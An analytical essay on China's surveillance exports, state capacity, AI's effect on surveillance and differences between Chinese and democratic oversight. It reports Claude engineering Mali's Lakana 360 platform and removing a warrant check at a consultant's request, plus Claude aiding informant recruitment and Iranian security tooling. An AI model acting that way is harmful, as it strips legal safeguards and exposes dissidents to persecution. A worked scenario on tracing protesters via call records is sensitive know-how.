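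These systems seem to do what their buyers wanted. But Pakistan would probably have had most of these powers without China, because its interception equipment is German and Emirati and its first firewall was Canadian.

### Ecuador and Serbia: the same cameras under different politics

In 2011, Ecuador began building ECU-911, a national emergency-call and camera network supplied by Chinese companies. By 2019 it had about 4,300 cameras and more than 3,000 staff. That year, The New York Times found that footage also went to the domestic intelligence agency, which had a record of following and intimidating opponents of Rafael Correa, president until 2017. Correa's successor replaced the agency but kept the cameras.

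Ecuador's murder rate fell by more than half between 2011 and 2017, then rose roughly eightfold by 2023 as drug gangs fought over the ports. The camera network looked like a success during the fall, but it was in place throughout, so it cannot have been the main influence on either change.

In 2019 Serbia's police announced that they would install 1,000 Huawei cameras with face recognition at 800 places in Belgrade. Local campaigners mapped the cameras, and the data protection commissioner rejected the police's assessment of the risks. In 2021 the government withdrew a bill to legalise biometric surveillance, and in 2022 it withdrew another. Officials said they had not switched on face recognition, though outsiders could not check this.

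Despite this resistance, Serbian police used other surveillance tools against activists. In December 2024 Amnesty International showed that police had unlocked journalists' and activists' phones with tools from Cellebrite, an Israeli company, and then installed Serbian-made spyware on some of the phones. By then a railway station canopy had collapsed in the city of Novi Sad, killing 16 people and setting off the country's largest protests in decades, which neither the cameras nor the spyware prevented.

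Rwanda likewise combines suppliers. The Observer (Uganda) describes a report alleging that the Rwandan government worked with Huawei and other firms to cover 55 percent of the capital, Kigali, with cameras. The report also alleges that the government used spyware from the Israeli company NSO against more than 3,500 phone numbers.

### Equipment, rules and results

A government can buy Chinese equipment without adopting Chinese rules, and can do both without getting Chinese results.

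Vietnam has rules much like China's. Since December 2024 it has required social media users to verify their accounts with a phone number or identity number. Yet for years it kept Huawei out of most of its mobile networks. By contrast, many African buyers have installed Chinese cameras with hardly any rules in place.

The best evidence that China's rules are spreading comes from plans for national internet gateways. Weber reports that Pakistan, Nepal and Cambodia have pursued systems that would route all international traffic through a single government-controlled point. The Jamestown Foundation goes further, arguing that governments that install Geedge's equipment also move towards Beijing's idea of normal internet governance. This may be true of some buyers, but Pakistan already held that idea when it was using a Canadian supplier.

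There is much less evidence that the buyers got the results China did. In June 2024, young Kenyans protesting against new taxes stormed parliament in Nairobi, where Huawei had installed cameras about a decade earlier, and the president dropped the tax bill. Protesters brought down Bangladesh's government that August, although Meiya Pico had trained the country's police. Uganda's president is still in power, but he had already ruled for more than thirty years when the cameras arrived.

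Weber replies that a government doesn't need to match China to frighten its opponents, and the examples of Uganda and Pakistan support his claim. Both used imported equipment to find particular people and punish or intimidate them, though neither reproduced China's network of grid workers and informers or its control over what companies publish.

The record therefore supports calling China a major supplier of surveillance technology that offers unusually easy credit and sells disproportionately to undemocratic governments. It offers little evidence that a government can buy China's system of digital governance along with the equipment. Buyers have mostly used the technology to speed up what they were already doing, and several could have bought much of it elsewhere.

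## What a state needs before the tools work, and whether AI supplies it

States that bought cameras and filters from China couldn't also buy accurate registers, grid workers or a police force that follows orders. Two older ideas from the study of states help explain why these matter so much.

### Reaching people and knowing who they are

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Mann (1984) distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is what rulers can do without negotiating with anyone outside the state. Infrastructural power, which is close to state capacity, is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its whole territory. Mann compares despots to a Red Queen who could have a man beheaded on command if he was at hand, but had trouble reaching him once he was out of sight. By contrast, even where a modern government can't execute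 anybody, its tax office can take money from nearly every wage in the country.

Mann called states with much despotic power and little infrastructural power "imperial", with ancient Rome as an example, and states with a lot of both "authoritarian". Democracies have infrastructural power without despotic power. China is clearly authoritarian in this sense, while many poor dictatorships are closer to Rome. AI would have to add a great deal of infrastructural power to turn an imperial state into an authoritarian one like China.

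The political scientist James Scott used the word "legibility" for a state's ability to know who and what is in its territory. In his lead essay for Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, he describes a road between the Connecticut towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. These names work for residents, but an ambulance dispatcher who hears "Durham Road" can't tell which of several roads the caller means, so the state calls it Route 77.

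Police from the capital struggle to identify people in a village where many men share a name and no house has a number. They need what James C. Scott calls a "local tracker", someone who knows the place and will help, but who can also mislead them. In 1427 the government of Florence tried to list every inhabitant of its territory. Only about a third of households in the city gave a second name, and only a tenth did in the countryside. The project failed, largely because people were slow to cooperate. Reason's *How to Think Like the Ruling Class* quotes a passage from Scott's book *Seeing Like a State* in which he says he came to see legibility as a central problem of government, because taxation, conscription and the "prevention of rebellion" all depend on it.

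A face recognition alert works only if somebody has already filed the person's photograph under the right name and an officer is close enough to go and find him.

### Seven things China had

Surveillance on the Chinese pattern needs at least seven things. China had an early form of most of them before its police had computers.

| What the state needs | What China had before digital technology | What it added later |
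|---|---|---|
| Reliable identity records | Household registers since antiquity, and a national system from 1958 | Identity cards in the 1980s, and cards with chips from 2004 |
| Connected phones and cameras | Wired loudspeakers in most villages by the 1970s | Phone numbers tied to legal identities, and about 700 million cameras |
| Electricity and computing | Decades of building rural power lines | Power for the last unconnected villages in 2015, and large data centres |
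| Staff who can use the output | Mass schooling, and paper files on workers and students | Large numbers of engineering graduates |
| Officers who act on it | Local police stations, and residents' committees from 1954 | Grid workers |
| Discipline against corruption | Party inspection bodies, the first founded in 1927 | Mass campaigns against corrupt officials, and software that audits accounts |
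| Domestic firms | State electronics factories and research institutes | Camera makers, internet platforms and AI companies |

China's limits on births, which it enforced most strictly from about 1980 to 2015, show how much a state can control with paper records. Officials tracked marriages, pregnancies and contraception in most villages, and they fined or forcibly sterilised many people who broke the rules. The policy also made the records less accurate, because parents hid children. By 2015 about 13 million people, roughly 1 percent of the population, had no household registration. Scott gives a French example of the same problem. When the state taxed houses by the number of doors and windows, peasants built houses with fewer of them.

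Discipline among officials is easy to overlook because no company sells it. A camera is useless if an officer takes a bribe to ignore a match, and a clerk who sells identity cards makes the register unreliable for every office that uses it. China has many corrupt officials, but the Party can find and punish enough of them to keep the records usable.

Domestic technology firms came last in China. Weber traces today's surveillance system to the police's Golden Shield project of 1998. In the project's early years, China bought network equipment from foreign companies such as Cisco and Nortel. Hikvision, now one of the world's largest camera makers, grew out of a state research institute in 2001. So a state can start without its own technology companies if it has money and the other six requirements.

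### What language models can supply

Many poor states have more records than they can use, such as handwritten land books, hospital ledgers and the forms phone dealers fill in when they sell a SIM card. African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* argues that AI's main effect in many African states is to make these scattered records searchable.

Suppose a government has 5 million handwritten pages. A clerk who types 50 pages a day would need about 400 years to copy them. A language model that uses 2,000 tokens a page could read them all for about $10,000, at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. Somebody would still have to photograph the pages, but 20 clerks could do that in a year if each photographed 1,000 pages a day.

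Models also reduce the need for people who speak the right language. Anthropic found that a China-aligned operator who spoke no Arabic spent several days trying to recruit informants with access to Uyghur fighters in Syria. Claude wrote his messages in the local dialect, translated the replies as they came in and, in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert, checked whether the messages sounded right. Models are much weaker in languages with little written text, and poor states have many such languages.

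The biggest change is in software. In Mali, a single consultant, probably working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to do most of the engineering for a national surveillance platform called Lakana 360. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards. It also flags people who use encryption, infers secret meetings and writes a dossier on any phone number. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the check for a warrant from the part that writes the dossiers. A few years ago, a project like this would have needed a team of engineers or a foreign contractor.

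Analysis is cheap too. *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous* (Weber, 2025) reports that in early 2025 DeepSeek's R1 was up to fifty times cheaper to run than o1, OpenAI's comparable model. A government that can download such a model needs far fewer analysts and hardly needs domestic software companies.

### What they leave unchanged

AI can't use records that don't exist. About half of the children under five in sub-Saharan Africa have no birth registration. African Arguments cites a 2025 finding that 49 African countries had at least one biometric system, which identifies people by traits such as fingerprints or faces, and that 35 used biometrics in elections. These systems are a start, but a voter roll leaves out children and unregistered adults, and it soon goes out of date.

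Mali has a biometric civil registry, and Lakana 360 can match people against it, but the government lacks control of its territory. Jihadist groups have held or contested much of the countryside for years, and in late 2025 they cut off so much of the capital's fuel that schools closed. The platform may show an officer in Bamako which village a phone is in, but he may have no safe way to get there.

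Better tools also give disloyal staff more information to misuse. An officer who can get a dossier on any number can blackmail a businessman or warn a suspect. A searchable digital register is also easier to steal than a village ledger, which can't be copied remotely. Whitehead (2026), in *ISS*, describes how attackers using AI agents broke into the technology authority of an unnamed North African government and took more than 300,000 national identity records. Anthropic attributes the attack to a Russian espionage group, which also took registry data on more than half a million companies.

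Electricity and chips limit video much more than text. A language model can run on one server with a diesel generator, while a camera network needs power and a data connection at every pole. Nigeria spent $470 million on roughly 10,000 smart cameras, according to ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria leads Africa in $470m AI surveillance spend*. That is about one camera for every 23,000 people, compared with one for every two people in China.

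*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems used by police, armies and welfare offices in six countries, including China's policing platform in Xinjiang. The features that helped authoritarian practices included central collections of administrative records, gaps in the law and staff who ignored the rules for human checks. A government could have all of these with mediocre AI. The study is small and relies on public documents about secretive projects, but its findings fit what happened to China's customers.

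### Phone records without a register

An imaginary dictatorship has 20 million people and 15 million active SIM cards. Its population register covers 40 percent of adults, and dealers have sold many SIM cards under false names. But the phone companies must hand over call records showing which phone contacted which other phone, when, and through which mast. The interior ministry downloads an open-weight model and runs it on one server. The figures that follow are illustrative.

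Suppose a crowd gathers in the capital's main square, and nearby masts record 12,000 phones. An officer asks the model, in ordinary words, to leave out phones that are also there on normal days, and it writes a database query that removes 9,000. A week later, 600 of the remaining 3,000 phones appear at another protest across town. The analysis takes a few minutes and requires no register.

The ministry now wants names for all 600 SIM cards, but only 240 have a genuine name attached. For the rest, the software can check where each phone is at night and whom it calls most often, while the model searches scanned voter lists and old police notebooks for someone who fits. Suppose this produces names for another 150 cards. If a quarter of these guesses are wrong, nearly 40 cards will be linked to the wrong person. The other 210 will remain anonymous, but their call records will still show police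 which local people they could question to find the users.

The ministry could also afford to listen to phone calls. If each of the 600 phones is in use for five minutes a day, that adds up to 50 hours of speech. A chip that transcribes 100 times faster than people talk could process it in half an hour. Transcribing every call in the country would take about 260 chips. At $30,000 each, they would cost about $8 million, a sixteenth of what Uganda's police paid for cameras. The ministry would also need equipment to record the calls, and the transcripts would be poor in languages with fewer speakers.

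Then the police have to act. If they can visit 20 people a day in the capital, they can reach the 390 named people in about three weeks. They can also order the phone companies to block all 600 SIM cards, including those whose owners they can't identify. Where people keep their savings in mobile money accounts, blocking a SIM card is a severe punishment, and the police can impose it without sending an officer. *Telecoms, Ubiquitous Surveillance and State Crime* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of Kenya, covers further security uses of phone networks, such as border monitoring, live tracking and alarms when particular phones come close to each other.

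The method fails against people who leave their phones at home, as experienced activists learn to do. It also gives the government few of the gentler methods that China has. The ministry can't stop someone from taking a bus that he pays for in cash, or threaten a pension he doesn't receive. The method is useful to the police but does little to help the government govern, because the government still doesn't know how many people live in the country, what they own or which children should be at school.

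### Who can switch it off

A poor state can get a language model in several ways, and each gives outsiders a different kind of power. If its officials use an American company's model over the internet, the company can see what they type and ban them. Anthropic banned the Malian consultant, which ended Claude's work on the software, but the ban came too late to stop the surveillance because the platform runs on local models inside the country.

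If a government rents computing power abroad, the provider can cut it off, and another state may be able to read its data. Africa Confidential's *Who governs Africa’s algorithms?* reports that Gulf states, Beijing and Washington are buying influence in Africa with data centres and other AI infrastructure. Weber argues that Chinese law makes whatever Chinese companies collect abroad available to the Party. The law does oblige companies to help the intelligence services, but that doesn't show how often they hand over a foreign government's records.

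A downloaded model is much safer for a dictator, since nobody can withdraw it. But he still depends on foreigners for chips and the next model, and China has proposed export controls that could cover its largest models. He probably also has nobody who could find a hidden instruction in the model. China's police can at least choose among several domestic suppliers, whose founders live under the Party's power.

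### Levelling or multiplying

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that AI helps weak and aspiring autocracies most. China spent decades adding digital tools to an existing network of neighbourhood committees and local officials. A government that could never have built such a system can now buy important parts of it ready-made. They add that China itself has gained less than people assume, since recorded incidents of dissent there have kept rising. That rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody knows how many incidents there would have been without the technology.

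Others expect AI to multiply whatever capacity a state already has, which would widen the gap between strong and weak states. In Gomes's (2026) mathematical model, a deeply autocratic regime can have fast-improving AI if its surveillance extracts data well. If it doesn't, deeper authoritarianism goes with declining AI technology and a poorer country. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) found that countries with more human capital, roughly education and skills, tended to have more growth in their AI sectors. UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warns that unequal starting points could widen the differences between countries' systems of government as well as their economies. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that about two in three people use AI in some rich countries, but only around 5 percent do in many poor ones.

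This evidence is mostly about economies. A country may need millions of users to get rich from AI, but Mali's intelligence service needed only one user. A ruler who can download a foreign model also has less reason to care whether his country's AI sector is shrinking.

A simple calculation shows why the two sides can look at the same facts and disagree. To stop an organiser, a state has to notice him, identify him and reach him. Suppose AI improves the first two steps but not the third:

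| | Strong state, before AI | Strong state, with AI | Weak state, before AI | Weak state, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers it notices | 80% | 95% | 20% | 80% |
| Of those, how many it identifies | 95% | 95% | 40% | 65% |
| Of those, how many it reaches | 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Organisers it stops | 68% | 81% | 2.4% | 16% |

With these invented numbers, the strong state keeps the same lead as before, about 66 percentage points, even though the weak state now stops more than six times as many organisers and the strong state's result rises by only a fifth. Even with perfect software, the weak state could not stop more than 30 percent of organisers, because its officers can't reach the rest.

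The last step matters less to a ruler who cares mainly about staying in power. Coups and uprisings usually succeed or fail in the capital, where even weak states have police. African Arguments points out that a government doesn't have to terrorise everyone if it can find the few people around whom others would gather. But this has limits. Kenya's authorities used surveillance against the youth protests of 2024 and 2025, in a crackdown that Amnesty International linked to more than 3,000 arrests and at least 128 deaths, but people came back to the streets the next year.

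A state's opponents can download the same models. Mann observed that techniques of power spread beyond the states that invent them. Writing began among temple officials in Mesopotamia and helped despots, but once simpler alphabets appeared, traders and village priests used it to build rival centres of power. AI may similarly help opponents plan, translate and check official claims. But they won't get the phone companies' call records, so the state keeps its advantage in surveillance.

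The biggest gains may go to states between these extremes, which have plenty of officers and informers but poor software. Weber thinks sceptics exaggerate how unusual China's security forces are, and gives the example of Iran, whose Basij militia had about a million members in 2022 in a country of 89 million. Iran also has identity records and control of its cities. Anthropic found two Iranian security units that used Claude to build tools for the same central case-management system, although they shared no staff or code. One belonged to an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year. Claude made up for what these units lacked, mainly engineers.

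The evidence therefore suggests that AI has a levelling effect on finding people and a multiplying effect on nearly everything a state does once it has found them. Mali will be a good test of this. If Lakana 360 works as designed, the government should get better at arresting its critics in Bamako but still be unable to collect taxes or post police officers in much of the countryside.

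## How Chinese and democratic surveillance differ

Unlike Mali, Britain and the United States have accurate registers, plenty of police and control of their territory, and they have much of the same technology as China. Yet a Londoner who criticises the government faces much less danger than someone who does so in Shanghai. People disagree about how fundamental that difference is.

### Degree or kind

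Some think Chinese and democratic surveillance differ only in degree. Police in both London and Zhengzhou compare passing faces with a list, without needing a judge's permission. Companies sell similar cameras and software to both kinds of government. Democratic governments also tend to widen surveillance programmes once they have them, and the United States secretly collected records of its citizens' phone calls for more than a decade. On this view, democracies are developing in the same direction as China but more slowly, and their laws offer little reassurance because they usually come years after the technology.

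Others think the difference is one of kind. The Party uses surveillance to protect its own rule, so the police can watch someone just for opposing it, and nobody outside the Party can make it stop. British police may use the same cameras, but their government can lose a court case or an election.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether outside limits on surveillance work in practice. If courts, journalists and voters rarely stop any of it, their formal powers make little difference.

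| | China | Britain and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| What the state collects | Faces, phone records, journeys, hotel stays and online activity, tied to legal identities | Much of the same, but more of it in separate hands; US agencies also buy data from brokers |
| For what purpose | Fighting crime, running services and protecting the Party's rule | Fighting crime and terrorism and controlling immigration, with some abuse against dissenters |
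| Who may refuse | Customers can sometimes refuse a company, but hardly anyone can openly refuse the police | Some people and companies, often at a price |
| Which court can stop it | None that is independent of the Party | Ordinary courts, if someone finds out and can sue |
| What the press can reveal | Very little at home; foreign journalists use leaks and tenders | A great deal, though sources risk prison |
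| What happens to a person flagged | Anything from a polite visit to detention without trial | Usually a police stop or a criminal case; for immigrants, possibly deportation |
| Whether voters can end it | No | Yes, but they seldom do |

### Face recognition in Britain and China

British police usually park a van with cameras in a busy street, put up signs and compare passing faces with a watchlist. The software immediately deletes the face data of anyone who doesn't match, and officers check each alert before acting on it. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists the results of each deployment. On 12 December 2025, police in the city centre compared 40,766 faces with a watchlist of 9,233 people, got 15 alerts and made one arrest. No Chinese police force is known to publish such a log.

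London's police scanned more than three million faces in 2025 and had 12 false alerts, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. But in an earlier annual report, eight of ten false alerts involved Black people. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the police called the imbalance statistically insignificant because the sample was so small. Yet even if 30 percent of the people scanned were Black, more than twice their share of London's population, chance alone would produce such a result only about one time in 600. The small sample probably can't explain the imbalance by itself, though a watchlist with many Black people on it could explain part of it.

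In February 2024 the system falsely matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, took the police to court. The police paid Thompson a settlement and rewrote their policy, although they had decided to review it two months before he sued.

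Thompson and Carlo then challenged the new policy and lost in April 2026. The High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) explains that police may use live face recognition only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests a wanted person will appear. Before each deployment, the police must consider whether it might deter people from lawful protest. The court found these limits clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

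British courts can restrain a police face recognition programme without deciding whether the country should have it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used face recognition unlawfully, because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The ruling forced police to write better rules, but it didn't make them give up the cameras. In the London case, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), stressed that weighing the merits of face recognition was not their job.

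British police are using face recognition more. Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, scanned 470,000 people during a six-month trial, with one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits the cameras with 173 arrests and reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent, but does not compare this with similar places. At the Notting Hill Carnival, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven. They stopped the other 79 because they were on a list. Chinese police treat many "key individuals" the same way, though the British list consists of people with convictions or cautions.

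The UK government plans a specific law and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a police force. But it is also tripling the number of vans and, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026), considering face recognition at transport hubs for immigration enforcement.

China also has rules on face recognition, and they can be quite useful against companies. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law professor, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that required visitors to scan their faces, and the court ordered the park to delete his data. Since June 2025, national rules have required companies to offer other ways of proving identity in most cases. But China's privacy law lets state bodies collect personal data without consent when their legal duties require it, and no Chinese court is known to have stopped a police face recognition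 programme.

Chinese police also keep much of what British police delete. Reuters found in 2022 that dozens of Chinese government bodies had bought "one person, one file" software, which sorts stored images and other data into a record for each individual. These records let police look up where someone went last month, even if nobody suspected him then. British police can't use their facial recognition vans to do this for people who weren't on the watchlist.

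### Immigration databases and police databases

The United States comes closest to the Chinese method in immigration enforcement. Researchers at Georgetown University found in 2022 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that finds and deports people, could obtain driving licence data on about three quarters of American adults. ICE also used utility company records. In 2025 it hired the software company Palantir to build a system that combines data on people it might deport.

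ICE also buys data. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. But agencies have argued that they may buy similar records from brokers, who get them from phone apps. The House of Representatives passed a bill against such purchases in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2026 California's governor vetoed a state bill to ban sales of precise location data, according to Crow's Nest's *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026).

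US courts have slowed the government's efforts to combine databases but have not stopped them. In August 2025 the Internal Revenue Service gave ICE the addresses of about 47,000 people. Many immigrants had filed tax returns because the government had promised to keep the returns confidential. A federal judge ruled that November that the transfer was unlawful and suspended the arrangement. In another case, a judge blocked immigration officers from using health insurance records from 20 states, then let them have basic details such as addresses.

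Refusing surveillance is also difficult. US immigration (ICE) officers carry a phone app that compares a person's face with about 200 million images. According to an internal document published by the technology news site 404 Media, people could not decline a scan, and the government would keep the photographs for 15 years, even those of US citizens.

The Hunan police application of 2018 gave an officer comparable information, plus hotel stays and bank records. But the consequences can be much worse in China. In Xinjiang, police used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to flag people as suspicious. According to a leaked police bulletin, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two thirds, to "education and training", meaning internment camps, without a trial.

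A person whom ICE detains can ask a federal judge to release him. This protection is limited, because immigrants have no right to a lawyer at public expense and immigration judges work for the Justice Department. A mistaken deportation can take months to reverse. But lawyers win some of these cases, often in public, while people held in the Xinjiang camps had no comparable way to get out.

### What followed the NSA revelations

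In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. One was an order from a secret court requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over daily records of all its customers' calls. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said.

The government had collected such records in bulk since 2001, and the secret court had approved the practice since 2006. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence had told the Senate that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Congress, the courts and the press failed to stop the programme for 12 years. This failure is the best evidence for the view that democratic limits are weaker than they look.

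The limits worked much better once the public knew about the programme. In 2014 an independent oversight board reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended bulk collection. The narrower replacement still gathered 534 million call records in 2017, though it had only 40 targets. The NSA shut it down by 2019, after receiving records the agency had no right to, and the legal authority lapsed in 2020.

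Another programme, authorised by a law known as Section 702, survived. The NSA uses it to collect foreigners' messages from American companies, which also brings in the messages of Americans who write to them. The FBI can search this material, and court documents released in 2023 showed that it had done so improperly more than 278,000 times, including searches for information about protesters and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Congress renewed the law in 2018 and again in 2024. Crow's Nest reports that Senators Adam Schiff and Ron Wyden have since demanded the release of another secret ruling.

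Snowden, the source of the most useful disclosure, faces espionage charges and lives in Russia, but the newspapers that published it won prizes. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor in Beijing, criticised the planned national internet ID in 2024, her post disappeared from Weibo. The Xinjiang documents came out abroad and led to sanctions by foreign governments, but no Chinese court or legislature investigated what they described.

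Voters can sometimes end a programme themselves. Both parties that formed the British government after the 2010 election had promised to abolish identity cards, and they destroyed the register. A later plan for mandatory digital ID lasted less than a year before the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dropped it in July 2026 (Hazell, 2026, *Digital ID scrapped and ECHR jurisdiction in the Court of Appeal*). At the local level, police in Plymouth unplugged number plate readers made by the American company Flock after the council voted to end the contract. But voters have little influence over a programme that all the main parties support, such as Section 702.

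The Chinese public can also force a change, but only by taking greater risks. The party-state shut down its covid travel-tracking app within weeks of the blank paper protests, but by then police had begun visiting the protesters.

### When a company refuses

A company in a democracy can refuse to help with surveillance, which a Chinese company can hardly do in public. In 2016 Apple refused to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's phone, and the FBI dropped its court case after finding another way in. Refusal does not always work. In 2008 Yahoo secretly fought an order to hand over users' data, but it lost and complied under threat of fines of $250,000 a day.

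The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested this power with a language model. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. In January 2026 it demanded the right to use the model for all lawful purposes. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

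According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the department said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal. But the two sides had different ideas of what the law forbids. Amodei pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract that allows every lawful use would therefore allow some of the surveillance he wanted to prevent.

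In early March the department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". It cancelled its contracts with the company and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts. An appeals court wrote that Anthropic's refusal prompted this decision, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026).

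Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws, and the results so far conflict. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California found that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. She also found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge argued that the law was not meant for a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

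Both rulings stand for now. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to do so.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) announced a deal to supply the department on 28 February, two days after Amodei's refusal. The deal allows use for all lawful purposes, but after criticism the two sides added a clause that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. OpenAI also runs its own safeguards on the system. If the clause holds, OpenAI got much of what Anthropic had asked for on surveillance. But words such as "intentionally" and "deliberate" are open to interpretation, and the parties can change the contract without Congress's approval.

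A company's refusal is therefore a fairly weak protection, since the government needs only one willing supplier. It is also an odd way to settle a public question. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a conservative think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a company should not have a "private veto" over lawful military operations, because elected leaders, unlike companies, answer to the public. EFF, a digital rights group, supports Anthropic in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) but shares part of this worry. It wants Congress to protect privacy by law, so that privacy doesn't depend on what a few executives will sell.

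Anthropic's dispute with the US military is still good evidence that Chinese and democratic surveillance differ in kind. Anthropic publicly refused the military, sued it, and won one of the two cases while continuing to do business. No Chinese technology company is known to have done anything similar. The dispute is also evidence that the difference can shrink, because other American companies have now seen what may happen to a company that refuses.

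### Authoritarian practices

Some scholars think it is a mistake to start by sorting countries into democracies and autocracies. In 2018 the political scientist Marlies Glasius proposed studying authoritarian practices instead. She defined these as organised actions that let powerful people escape accountability to those they control, through secrecy, disinformation or silencing critics. Such practices can occur under any regime, including within a single agency of an otherwise democratic state.

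By this definition, the NSA's phone records programme was an authoritarian practice, since officials hid it and misled the Senate about it. Live face recognition in London mostly isn't, because the police put up signs, publish their policy and answer for it in court. It may still invade people's privacy, which Glasius treats as a separate problem. Classifying whole countries as democratic or authoritarian would miss this difference between the two programmes.

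Comparing what governments do, instead of only asking whether they are democracies, can also reveal trouble early. One case in the United States resembled Chinese practice. In March 2025 immigration officers detained Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student in Massachusetts, after she co-wrote a student newspaper article criticising her university's response to the war in Gaza. There is no evidence that software picked her out, but the State Department was reportedly planning to use AI to review foreign students' social media. A judge ordered her release after six weeks, and another later ruled that the policy of targeting foreign students for such speech was unconstitutional.

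Sania and colleagues also focused on practices when they compared Xinjiang's platform with systems such as British face recognition vans and Flock's number plate readers. They found features that help authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although they had expected these features to differ greatly between regimes. They warned that when many agencies and companies share a system, each can blame the others for abuses.

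Critics object that this way of thinking blurs real differences, and the study partly supports them. Sania and colleagues compare how governments designed and ran the systems, and deliberately leave aside their scale, purpose and effects. Those account for most of the differences between a van in Croydon and a platform that helped send more than 15,000 people to camps in a week. One of the study's own cases also shows a difference, because Amsterdam tested a model for spotting welfare fraud, found that it was biased and dropped it. The study is good evidence that democracies can build dangerous systems, but it can't show that those systems are as dangerous in practice as China's.

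### What could change

The differences of degree include how much data the state collects, how long it keeps the data and how many uses it allows. These differences can narrow quickly. Installing fixed cameras in every British city would take money and a few policy changes, and AI makes it cheaper for any government to combine records it already has.

In democracies, people outside the ruling organisation can order a surveillance programme to stop and usually expect to be obeyed, peaceful opposition is not a legal ground for surveillance, and rulers can lose office. China lacks these limits entirely, which makes the difference one of kind. Its courts answer to the Party, which treats organised opposition as a threat to be prevented.

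But all these differences depend on institutions that can weaken. In January 2025, President Trump removed three members of the oversight board that had examined the phone records programme, leaving it with too few members to work normally. Secret courts can approve surveillance that the public would reject. A government can also ignore judges, or punish companies and journalists until they stop challenging it.

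The amount of data a democracy keeps therefore matters even while its courts work well. A future government could quickly defy the courts and use any national record of people's faces and movements that earlier governments had collected. Without such a record, it would need years to build one.

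## How past predictions about China and technology fared

The warning that a future government may misuse today's data is a forecast, and many of the famous forecasts about China and technology over the past few decades were wrong. Some people expected the internet to free China, and others expected computers to give the Party total control by 2020.

Scoring a forecast fairly requires its original wording, its date, some idea of what would have counted as success, and a record of what had happened by December 2026. When a forecast includes a probability, statisticians can use the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. If the event never happened, a forecaster who gave it an 80 percent chance scores 0.64, while one who gave it 20 percent scores 0.04. The best-known forecasts about China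 contain no probabilities, so they allow only rougher judgments.

### Nailing Jell-O to the wall

In March 2000 US President Bill Clinton wanted Congress to normalise trade with China, which was about to join the World Trade Organization. In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* (Clinton, 2000), he predicted that mobile phones and cable modems would spread liberty. He joked that China's attempt to crack down on the internet was like "trying to nail Jell-O to the wall".

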